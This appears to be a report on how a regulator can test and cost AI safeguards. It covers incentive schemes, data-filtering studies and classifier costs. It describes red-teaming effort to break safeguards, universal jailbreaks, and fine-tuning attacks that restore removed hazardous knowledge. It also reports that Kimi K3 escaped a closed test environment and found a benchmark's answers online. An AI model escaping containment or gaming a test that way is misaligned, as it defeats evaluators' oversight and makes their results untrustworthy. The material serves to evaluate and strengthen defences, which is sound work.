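Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on research that would cut its yearly compliance cost from $50 million to $30 million. If the rule stays the same, the research pays for itself within a year. If the agency responds by tightening the rule until compliance costs $50 million again, the developer loses $10 million. If it expects this, the developer would do better not to look for the cheaper method. It could then truthfully tell the agency that it knows of none, and a subpoena would not help the agency because there would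 be no research records to obtain.

Competition can reverse the motive, giving a developer a reason to tell the agency that a strict rule is easy to meet. In *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (2006), Steven Puller showed that when a few firms compete, one of them may innovate in order to get a stricter standard, because the standard raises its rivals' costs more than its own. If a developer can meet a strict rule for $30 million while its rivals would have to spend $80 million, it may gain more from their difficulties than it spends on compliance. A company that hosts its own models might likewise praise a monitoring requirement that open-weight competitors could not satisfy.

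Which motive is stronger probably depends on how quickly rivals can copy the technique. If they can copy it within weeks, the inventor faces a stricter rule and gains hardly any advantage. If the technique relies on something only one company has, such as its own chips or years of customer data, that company has more to gain by advertising the technique.

Amodei writes that Anthropic wants to show "by example that responsible practices are possible" so that other companies adopt them. This aim may be both sincere and good for business. The agency does not have to judge the motive if it can run the safeguard itself and try it on another developer's model.

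Yao's and Puller's models describe incentives but cannot show how often companies act on them. There is direct evidence that some carmakers agreed to hold back. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

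### Comparing developers with one another

One way to make a company's exaggeration useless to it is to ignore its own figure. Andrei Shleifer proposed this in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), for regulated monopolies such as local utilities. The regulator bases each company's allowance on what the others spend:

allowance for firm i = (sum of the costs of all the other firms) ÷ (n − 1)

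where n is the number of firms. Suppose five firms have costs of $40 million, $45 million, $50 million, $55 million and $110 million. The most expensive firm receives the average of the other four, $47.5 million, and loses heavily. The cheapest receives $65 million and keeps the difference of $25 million. If the cheapest firm reports $80 million instead of its true cost of $40 million, its own allowance does not change.

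A firm also keeps every dollar it saves, so it has a strong reason to find cheaper methods. In Shleifer's basic model, the regulator also pays each firm the average amount that the other firms spend on finding such methods, and identical firms all reach the efficient cost level. The scheme stops working if companies expect a rescue, so the regulator has to be willing to let a wasteful firm go bankrupt.

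This model fits AI developers badly. There are only about five leading ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). With so few, one false report has a large effect. In the example, the cheapest firm's exaggeration of $40 million would raise every rival's allowance by $10 million. If all five exaggerated by $40 million, each would receive $40 million more. Five companies could easily agree to do this, perhaps through a trade association that helps them prepare their cost estimates.

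Their products also differ. Shleifer suggested that the regulator estimate how cost varies with observable differences between firms, then adjust for those differences. An agency might adjust for the number of requests and for whether the developer hosts its model. It would then have to estimate three numbers from five firms, leaving almost no data to test the result.

The monopolies in Shleifer's model served separate markets and had no reason to hurt one another, but AI developers compete for the same customers, so one might understate its costs to make the others look wasteful. An AI agency also does not set prices, so it has no allowance to give or withhold.

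The comparison still helps the agency decide which claims need an explanation. If four developers report that a classifier adds between 1% and 3% to the cost of answering a request and a fifth reports 20%, the agency can ask the fifth what is different about its product. The agency should collect the figures separately, forbid the companies from discussing them beforehand, and check them against the computing logs. The median is a safer summary than the average because one extreme report can't move it far.

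### Rewarding an accurate forecast

The companies that run Britain's electricity and gas networks knew their future costs better than the energy regulator, Ofgem, did. They also had a strong reason to forecast high, because Ofgem decided how much they could collect from customers. To encourage honest forecasts, Ofgem offered them a menu of contracts from 2004. Companies that forecast lower costs could keep a larger share of any savings and got a higher bonus.

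The following menu uses invented figures. The regulator covers the company's actual cost and adds a reward:

reward = bonus + share × (forecast − actual cost)

| Forecast | Bonus | Share | Reward if the cost is £80m | Reward if the cost is £100m | Reward if the cost is £120m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80m | £12m | 50% | **£12m** | £2m | −£8m |
| £100m | £4m | 30% | £10m | **£4m** | −£2m |
| £120m | £0 | 10% | £4m | £2m | **£0** |

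A company that expects to spend £80 million gets £12 million if it forecasts that amount. If it forecasts £100 million, it gets 4 + 0.3 × 20 = £10 million, and if it forecasts £120 million, it gets only 0.1 × 40 = £4 million. A company that expects to spend £120 million gets nothing for an honest forecast, but it would lose £2 million by forecasting £100 million and £8 million by forecasting £80 million. The honest forecast, shown in bold, pays the most in every column.

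To design such a menu, the regulator compares each pair of neighbouring rows. Call the lower forecast L and the higher one H. Honesty pays if

share for H × (H − L) < bonus for L − bonus for H < share for L × (H − L)

The left side stops a low-cost company from overstating its costs, and the right side stops a high-cost company from understating them. The difference in bonus between the £80 million and £100 million forecasts is £8 million, which lies between £6 million and £10 million. The difference between the £100 million and £120 million forecasts is £4 million, which lies between £2 million and £6 million.

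Ofgem's real menus had more rows and expressed each forecast as a percentage of Ofgem's own estimate, so the regulator still needed engineers who could produce that estimate. The method also gives a company that chooses the bottom row little reason to avoid waste, because the company keeps only 10% of what it saves. The ratchet effect can return too, because a company that expects Ofgem to use this year's low cost against it in the next review may give up £2 million now to protect a larger sum later. Ofgem replaced the menus with a different incentive scheme for the price controls that began in 2021.

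A menu would suit AI better than a yardstick in some respects. The reward depends only on the company's own forecast and result, so it doesn't matter that developers are few and their products differ. If they agreed to forecast high, each would lose money by keeping the agreement. But the agency can't fund the rewards through customers' bills, and taxpayers would be unlikely to welcome bonuses for some of the world's richest companies. Even if they did, a few million pounds would not persuade a developer to accept a rule that might delay its next model.

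### What could replace payment

An agency that cannot pay could offer time or convenience instead. The proposal below is inferred from the economics above and has no record of success.

Suppose some developers need six months to install a safeguard and others need twelve, and the agency can't tell which are which. It could offer two options:

1. A deadline in six months, with a short application and occasional spot checks.
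2. A deadline in twelve months, with a full independent review and monthly progress reports.

Suppose six extra months are worth $12 million to a developer, the longer procedure costs $15 million more, and missing a deadline brings a $40 million penalty. A developer that can finish in six months would lose $3 million by pretending to need twelve. One that needs twelve would save $15 million by choosing the early deadline but then pay $40 million for missing it, so both developers do best by reporting honestly.

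The scheme depends on the value of delay, which the agency has to estimate and which may differ enormously between companies. If a delay is worth $50 million to the largest developer, no saving in paperwork will persuade it to choose the early deadline. The agency could then make delay less attractive, for example by requiring a cruder safeguard that blocks a wider range of requests until the better one is ready. This burden grows with the developer's traffic, and the value of delay probably does too. Whether or not the agency adds this requirement, the simpler procedure should save paperwork without lowering the level of protection.

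To weaken the ratchet effect, the agency could promise that for two years after a developer discloses a cheaper technique, it will not use the lower cost as a reason to tighten the rule. The promise should leave it free to respond to new jailbreaks. The agency could also make rivals share the cost of a demonstration they benefit from. Similarly, American pesticide law often lets a company rely on a competitor's safety studies if it pays compensation.

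Penalties for dishonesty work better for records than for forecasts. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. A prosecutor could show that a developer concealed a successful test, but would struggle to show that it never believed its own prediction for 2028. The agency should therefore require a senior executive to certify that the company's records are complete, and publish a running score of how accurate each company's forecasts have been.

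## Testing whether the technique works

An agency can spend an afternoon or several million dollars finding out whether a safeguard works. It should take the cheap steps first, because one of them may settle the dispute:

1. Look for a developer that already uses the technique.
2. Reproduce the best published result.
3. Build a small version.
4. Attack it.
5. Check whether the safeguard has damaged useful abilities.
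6. Judge whether the result would hold in a full-sized product.

The first step often produces only a lead. By 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material out of their training data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. An agency that stopped at this step could have told a reluctant developer that its competitors used filtering, but not that filtering worked.

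### Building a model that never read the dangerous material

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, built and attacked filtered models themselves. They studied open-weight models, which are hard to protect because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it, or train it further on text they choose. Earlier protections had typically failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. A developer could therefore plausibly say that no safeguard survives the release of the weights.

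The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. In the first, they searched it for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier sorted the remaining documents into hazardous and ordinary biology.

The researchers tried a strict version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

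They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The control was an identical model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, so any large difference in the models' knowledge of dangerous biology probably came from the filter. The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains an already trained model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful topics.

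To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on harmless facts close to the dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, while guessing among four options should score 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

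Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of other subjects or common sense. However, the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their test of ordinary biology because those topics overlapped with the removed material, so the study does not show how much less useful the filtered model would be to a virologist or a doctor. An agency should measure the effect on those users separately, since they are the most likely to complain.

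The classifier used 0.83% as many calculations as training a model did. Filtering took relatively more machine time, occupying 80 advanced chips for a day and a half. At the chip speed assumed earlier for a feasibility team's experiments, that is about 14% of the machine time needed to train one of these models. But a developer can filter a dataset once and train many models on it.

### Retraining the models on hazardous biology

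The most important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections.

The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge, but the models protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered theirs. The articles had not supplied this knowledge, so it must have been in those models all along. An agency can use this cheap test to find out whether hazardous knowledge is absent from a model or only suppressed.

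EleutherAI has published the models and the code. The main attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the rental price assumed earlier, so an agency could reproduce it before paying to train a model of its own.

The filter did not stop models from understanding and using dangerous material supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passages, and a model with both protections withstood more kinds of attack than a model with either one. But no defence worked when the attackers fine-tuned a model and also supplied the passages.

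### What the study proves about open-weight models

O'Brien and colleagues built a safeguard that remains in an open-weight model after download and withstands a fair amount of tampering, so the general claim that open-weight models cannot be safeguarded is false. A developer can still argue that the safeguard is too weak, too expensive or unproven for its own model, but an agency can test each of these narrower claims.

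The study doesn't show that an attacker with time and money would fail. The researchers point out that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get. The hazardous-biology documents they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering can't prevent retraining but does make it expensive. An agency could make this point in court if someone objects that anyone with the weights can restore what the developer removed, though nobody has yet worked out how expensive retraining would be.

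The limit on prompts matters most for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find a dangerous document can also read it without the model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need the model to explain the document.

The models were also small, worked only with text, and had not been trained as chatbots. They answered quiz questions, which is a very different task from helping someone in a laboratory. UK AISI took part in the study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a few months later in December 2025, describes early evidence that removing harmful data can work, but says it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

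### A model 400 times larger

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

The company then measured the effect with its own test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

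Further training raised the hacking score by 57.2 percentage points, and filtering lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% versus 9.5%), but an attacker can usually try again or choose another target.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of an existing model, Kimi K3. Maier reports that the company removed security data only from two later stages of training, so the model kept anything it had learned about hacking before then. Moonshot also left in general coding tasks, and aimed to keep the model behind the best closed models rather than make it harmless. A developer that removed more data might have got a lower score, though its model would probably have been worse at programming.

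An agency can independently test only one of the two models being compared. Moonshot at first offered the filtered model only through its own services, and said it would publish the full weights by 4 November. The weights let outsiders test that model, but only Moonshot has the version trained without the filtering. Before relying on the result, an agency would need a copy of that version too, or at least permission to run its own tasks on it.

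### Facts and skills

Filtering may work less well for skills than for facts. A fact, such as which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air, may appear in only a few hundred papers. If the developer removes those papers, the model has nowhere else to learn the fact. Writing an attack on a program requires skills that every good programmer needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how memory is laid out, and trying again after an error. A developer can't remove all the text that teaches those skills and still sell a coding assistant.

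O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction to explain why other researchers, after filtering toxic text out of training data, sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. Their hypothesis doesn't mention hacking, though extending it to hacking is reasonable.

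There is some evidence, however, that filtering can limit a skill, at least until later training supplies it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects such results with an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's classifiers block most hacking requests, so its answers would have contained few examples of hacking. If the allegation is true, this shortage may have held back K3's hacking while its other abilities improved.

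The two filtering experiments differ in subject, model size, stage of training and type of test, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. An agency could test whether the subject mattered by training two models of the same size on the same data, except with biology removed from one model's data and hacking from the other's, and then attacking both in the same way.

### Judging whether a result will hold at full size

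Suppose an agency cannot afford to train a model with trillions of parameters, so it trains filtered models with 2, 8 and 32 billion and attacks each one by retraining it. After retraining, the models score 4, 7 and 10 percentage points above chance on the dangerous questions, so each fourfold increase in size added 3 points. A model with about 2 trillion parameters is three more fourfold increases away, so the agency would expect it to score 19 points above chance. A filter that looked almost perfect in the smallest model might therefore give much less protection in the full-size model.

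These figures are invented, and three data points are weak support for a forecast 64 times beyond the largest experiment. The trend could flatten, or it could steepen if large models can work out missing facts from the basic science they still know. The agency should publish the range as well as the central estimate. It can then ask the developer to test one large model on the developer's own machines. If the developer refuses, the agency can still say that its forecast is the best available evidence.

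### Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to break it

Filtering tries to remove an ability, while refusal training and classifiers try to block access to one. The natural way to test a block is to pay skilled people to try to get past it, which is called red-teaming. Measuring how much effort a jailbreak took is more useful than recording whether one was found, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

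AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. Another model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both models' safeguards failed, but the second model's took about 40 times as much expert work to break.

| Test | Harmful requests | Effort to break the safeguard |
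|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier of two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI, model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| UK AISI, newest ChatGPT in spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | Under $300 each |
| FAR.AI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Chemical, biological or cyber | No universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000 |

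The ChatGPT figure comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the last two rows come from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The third row concerns hacking, and AISI had found that developers usually defend biology much better than other subjects, so the first three rows don't show that progress was made and then stopped. To show a trend, an agency has to keep the type of request, the testers' skill and the definition of success the same across tests.

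AISI also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It concluded that the strength of a safeguard depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into it. A regulator can use this finding to challenge a developer with a weak safeguard who says nobody could do better. The finding doesn't help with open-weight models, where AISI saw much less progress and where attackers can cheaply remove a trained refusal.

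When testers find no jailbreaks, the agency can estimate only a minimum for the average time needed to find one. Suppose they work for 1,000 hours without finding any. If jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only 5% (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). It can therefore claim that finding a jailbreak takes at least about 333 hours on average, but not that it takes at least 1,000. This minimum applies only to testers of similar skill. It may also stop being true once somebody publishes a new method of attack, so the agency should repeat the test every few months.

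### Australia's trial of age checks

Governments have commissioned independent trials of contested techniques before, including outside AI safety. In November 2024, Australia passed a law requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Critics doubted that platforms could check ages accurately without collecting a lot of personal data.

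The government hired a British testing company, the Age Check Certification Scheme, to run the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial examined more than 60 products from 48 suppliers, including ones that checked identity documents, estimated age from faces, or guessed it from online behaviour. The evaluators reviewed the suppliers' documents, ran technical tests and had school students try some of the products.

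The final report, from August 2025, concluded that platforms could check ages privately, efficiently and effectively, though no single product suited every situation. The evidence on face scans was less encouraging for a rule with a strict age limit of 16. In June, the Australian broadcaster ABC had reported that the scans estimated students' ages to within 18 months in only 85% of cases. The final report acknowledged that face estimates are uncertain for people near the limit and recommended checking their ages with a second method. It also found that some suppliers were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed because they expected regulators to ask for it.

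Critics objected that the testing company earns money by certifying age-check products, so it had an interest in the market growing. A privacy campaigner on the trial's advisory board resigned before the final report came out. A more basic weakness was that the trial set no minimum accuracy for the products, so "can be done" might describe a system that wrongly admits 2% of 15-year-olds or one that admits 30%. The trial gave the government good evidence that a method exists, but much less about how well the law would work.

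An agency testing AI safeguards could avoid this problem by publishing the pass mark before it invites anyone to take part.

### Britain's trial of message scanning

In 2021 the British government set up the Safety Tech Challenge Fund to look for ways to detect child sexual abuse material in services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and receiver can read a message. Companies such as Signal said nobody could scan these messages without destroying the privacy that encryption provides.

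The fund gave five projects up to £85,000 each to build prototypes. Most of the prototypes would examine images on the user's device, outside the encrypted part of the service. Some compared images with known abuse material, while others used AI to recognise new material. REPHRAIN, a research centre led by the University of Bristol, evaluated the prototypes separately. It first consulted outsiders on its criteria, which included security, privacy, fairness and whether users could dispute a wrong result.

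REPHRAIN published its evaluation in 2023 and found that none of the five tools was ready for use. It also concluded that a service can't guarantee that messages stay confidential if software inspects all of them before encryption. Its researchers warned that the tools had no built-in protection against a later government using them to look for something else.

Some experts disagreed. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agencies, had argued in 2022 that services could safely scan content on users' devices in many situations. They wanted critics to consider specific designs instead of rejecting the whole approach.

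REPHRAIN's two findings deserve different weight. Five small teams with a few months and £85,000 each could hardly have produced a finished product, so their failure is weak evidence of what a large company could build. The confidentiality problem follows from the design, so a better-funded scanner would have it too. Whether that makes scanning infeasible depends on whether the requirement includes complete confidentiality, which is a decision for Parliament rather than engineers.

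Later that year Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which gave the regulator, Ofcom, a power to require scanning. But in September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use the power only where scanning was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The companies treated this as a concession, while the government said its policy had not changed. The trial had shown that the tools were not ready, and the government kept the power in case better ones appeared.

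Britain's arrangement was sounder in one respect, because different people built and judged the tools, and the judges discussed their criteria in public beforehand. But Australia's trial covered far more finished products. A trial of AI safeguards could combine the two approaches by inviting every developer to submit a working system and paying an outside team to judge the systems against a published standard.

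### Errors that can spoil a test

Weak attackers make a safeguard look stronger than it is. AISI's experts took seven hours to develop one attack, and AISI expected a novice to take far longer. An agency can check its testers by giving them, without warning, a model with a known weakness. If they miss it, their failure to break the developer's model is only weak evidence that its safeguards work. The same caution applies to retraining attacks, since O'Brien and colleagues say that better attacks would probably have recovered more from their filtered models.

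A developer that tunes a classifier on one set of harmful requests and then tests it on similar ones will also get an inflated result. The agency should write its own requests and keep some secret until the final test. It should also cut off the model's internet access, because the model may look up the answers. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a closed test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

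Small experiments can hide errors that matter at full size. Suppose one in every 1,000 tokens in a dataset is hazardous, and a filter misses 1% of the hazardous tokens. In a dataset of 550 billion tokens, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, 5.5 million hazardous tokens get through. In a dataset of 15 trillion, the same filter lets through 150 million, about half the amount used in that paper's retraining attack. A model trained on the larger dataset could therefore learn a lot more from the hazardous text that remains, even though the filter is equally accurate in both cases.

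The opposite mistake is to treat a team's failure as proof that something is impossible, since even a capable team can fail for reasons specific to its own work. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about dangerous biology, because they thought this would make the true facts harder to restore. It did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. Yet researchers at Anthropic had already shown on a smaller scale that training on invented documents can change what a model treats as true.

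The team suspected that its false documents contradicted one another and that the models had learned to exploit the quiz. It concluded that the method was hard to use at scale and needed better documents. An agency whose attempt fails should publish a similar account, including what it tried, how long it spent and what it would change, so another team can try again.

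## Estimating what the technique costs

In bottom-up costing, the agency lists the parts of a technique, prices each one and adds them up. If the developer disagrees with the total, it has to say which price is wrong, and the two sides can measure that part. The agency could instead start from the developer's total and cut it, perhaps by half as a first guess from the record of earlier disputes. If a developer said that a safeguard would cost $500 million a year, the agency's estimate would then be $250 million, but nobody could check that figure because nobody would know which part of the original was wrong.

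### Taking an engine apart

The EPA did this for car technology at its National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Engineers there ran cars and engines on test rigs, then used the measurements in a computer simulation that predicted how much fuel a car would save with, say, a different gearbox. To find out what such changes would cost, the EPA paid for teardowns, in which specialists take a product apart and price every component.

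For a study published in 2010, the engineering company FEV, working with the cost consultants Munro & Associates, compared an ordinary 3.0-litre six-cylinder engine with a turbocharged 2.0-litre four-cylinder engine that could do the same job on less fuel. They dismantled both engines and ignored the parts that were the same. For each remaining part they estimated the material, labour, machine time, scrap and supplier's profit, assuming a mature factory that made about 450,000 engines a year.

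The smaller engine cost about $69 more to make. The turbocharger and new fuel system were expensive, but the engine had two fewer cylinders and needed one cylinder head instead of two. When the team compared a turbocharged 3.5-litre V6 with a 5.4-litre V8, the V6 cost about $846 more. It needed two turbochargers and still had two cylinder heads, and the V8 it replaced was a fairly simple design. The cost of turbocharging therefore depended heavily on which engine the manufacturer would otherwise have built.

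A National Academies committee reviewed the government's fuel economy estimates in 2015. It thought that teardowns and full simulations had added substantially to their value and recommended more of both, though its own figures for some technologies differed significantly from the government's. A teardown leaves out research, warranties and head-office costs, so the EPA multiplied the cost of the parts by a factor to cover them. The committee found this method sound but said that the factors lacked an empirical basis.

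The laboratory's influence has varied with politics. In 2018 EPA staff told the White House that the Transportation Department's analysis for a weaker fuel economy rule contained serious errors, but the government still based its proposal largely on that analysis. The Ann Arbor Observer explained that vehicle standards developed in Ann Arbor rested on the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The EPA's administrator set out to reverse that finding in 2025, and the agency completed the reversal in February 2026.

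The laboratory still operates, and the EPA reported that its deputy administrator toured it and met staff in April 2026. But WEMU's *AFGE union workers at Ann Arbor's EPA lab face continuing challenges* (2025) reports that staff departures had reduced the laboratory's capacity to monitor air quality, and a union official blamed federal cuts.

An agency can estimate what a classifier costs to run by running a comparable open model on rented chips, recording how much text the model reads and how long it takes, and finding out what share of requests the classifier has to examine. The agency needs the developer's records mainly for the volume of traffic and the cost of answering an ordinary request.

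### What to put on the list

A developer's estimate often covers only the cost of computing. A full list for an AI safeguard has at least eight items:

| Item | How to price it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | Weeks of work in project records × the full cost of an engineer | The firm |
| Retraining | Chip-hours beyond the training already planned | The firm |
| Extra computing per request | Chip time for the safeguard ÷ chip time for the answer | The firm |
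| Delay to users | Requests delayed × seconds added × value of users' time | Users |
| Lost sales from false positives | Revenue from customers who leave − the cost of serving them | The firm, while its rivals gain |
| Lost capability | Value of the work that users can no longer do | Users |
| Staff | People who update the safeguard, review alerts and answer complaints | The firm |
| Postponed release | Profit and benefit to users lost for each week of delay | The firm and users |

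A developer can often reduce one of these costs by accepting more of another. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. It accepted more false positives because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An agency that counted only the false positives would overstate the safeguard's cost to a developer that could wait, and an agency that counted both the false positives and the delay in full would count the same problem twice.

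Lost capability is easy to confuse with false positives. After an update in August, Fable 5 answered far more everyday medical questions but still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. A virologist with a legitimate question may get a weaker answer as a result, but the false positive rate won't include that loss because the classifier did what Anthropic intended. Programmes that give vetted scientists access to the full model reduce the loss, but the vetting costs money.

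A technique's cost to the firm can be higher or lower than its cost to society. If a customer leaves for a competitor that offers an equally good service, the developer loses a sale but society loses very little. The developer may lose nothing if the customer stays and spends ten minutes rewording a harmless question, but the customer has lost that time. Economic feasibility depends on the firm's costs. An agency that is also legally required to compare costs and benefits needs to estimate the costs to society. Fraas and colleagues note that the EPA has often stopped at the firm's costs, leaving out costs such as lost profits or money diverted from better investments.

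The agency also has to separate the added cost of the rule from what the firm would have spent anyway. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. That was a cost of the safeguards, but no rule required it. If a government now required similar classifiers, the added cost for Anthropic might be close to zero, apart from the paperwork, while a rival without classifiers would have to pay nearly the full cost of adding them.

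The deadline can also change the cost of retraining by a factor of 100 or more. A rule that forces a developer to discard a finished model and train a new one on filtered data adds the cost of a whole training run. If the rule applies to the next model, which the developer was going to train anyway, most of the added cost is for filtering, which took under 1% as many calculations as training in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

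### How the cost of one safeguard changed

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest published series of costs for any AI safeguard. In January 2025, Anthropic first estimated that they would require 23.7% extra computing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It calculated this from the cost of each token on a sample of real requests, assuming an efficient implementation.

The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. It also applied only to classifiers for chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same method with the broader set of rules from their earlier tests, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. An agency that used the 0.38 figure to estimate the effect of a broader safeguard could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

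In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that the successor would add about 1% to computing costs. Comparing this with 23.7% overstates the improvement, because the 1% is for Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. Opus 4's list price was five times Sonnet's, so if prices follow costs, the original classifiers would have added a little under 5% to the cost of running Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They set the cost of their version of the old system at 100 and measured the later designs against it:

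| System | Relative computing cost | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

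The computation required fell by over 96% while attackers found fewer weaknesses, although the systems did not all protect the same Claude model. The refusal rate fell by about a third in this comparison, from 0.073% to 0.05%. Anthropic announced an 87% drop, using 0.38% as the old system's rate. The final system also refused more requests than either of the two designs before it.

Most of the saving came from using the expensive classifier on only some requests. In the third design, a smaller model checked all traffic and passed on about 10%. That first check accounted for roughly 77% of the total cost, so the researchers replaced it with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers a model has already computed while writing its answer and therefore needs almost no computing of its own. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Part of the saving came from ordinary engineering,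 as switching the larger classifier to a newer model and tidying up the software cut its cost to a third.

The series shows that the 23.7% overhead came from one design on one model, before anyone had spent much time reducing it. If a developer quotes such a figure, an agency can reasonably ask whether the developer has tried checking requests in two stages.

The evidence from one firm's series is still weak. The company chose what to measure and had a reason to advertise success. A developer whose costs stayed high would be less likely to publish. The company could also use methods that some firms can't, since a firm that rents another developer's model usually has no access to the numbers a probe reads.

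Google's work is better support because Google is a competitor that tried the same idea on its own model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking every request with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running Gemini. The researchers built a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used a language model only when the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. They warn that probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, and that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt. Google now uses such probes in its products.

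Other safeguards still require a lot of computing. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that in some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing to have a model reason about safety. That adds 19% to the computing used for everything else (16 ÷ 84). OpenAI uses this system partly for images and video, which it checks step by step, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing it takes to protect a text chatbot.

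Newer safeguards can also block more harmless requests than older ones. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to block many more because it had deliberately set a much wider margin of safety for a more dangerous model. It reported that they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That upper limit can't be compared with the January system's 0.05% of requests, since a session can contain many requests, some interventions were correct, and Fable 5's safeguards also covered cyberattacks.

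Interventions then became rarer again. The August update cut biology interventions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of the company's coding tool about 60% fewer interventions for hacking, partly because Anthropic decided to let the new model look for software flaws. An agency should not count that part of the reduction as technical progress, because it comes from a weaker requirement. Even so, Anthropic expected the new model's cyber safeguards to intervene more often than those of its less capable Opus 5. A forecast that extended the 2025 decline in a straight line would have missed these changes.

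### Costing a screening rule

In an invented example, an agency wants to require developers to check whether each request seeks help with a serious attack. One developer spends $2 billion a year running its models. It says a good classifier adds 25% to the cost of each answer, so the rule would cost it $500 million a year.

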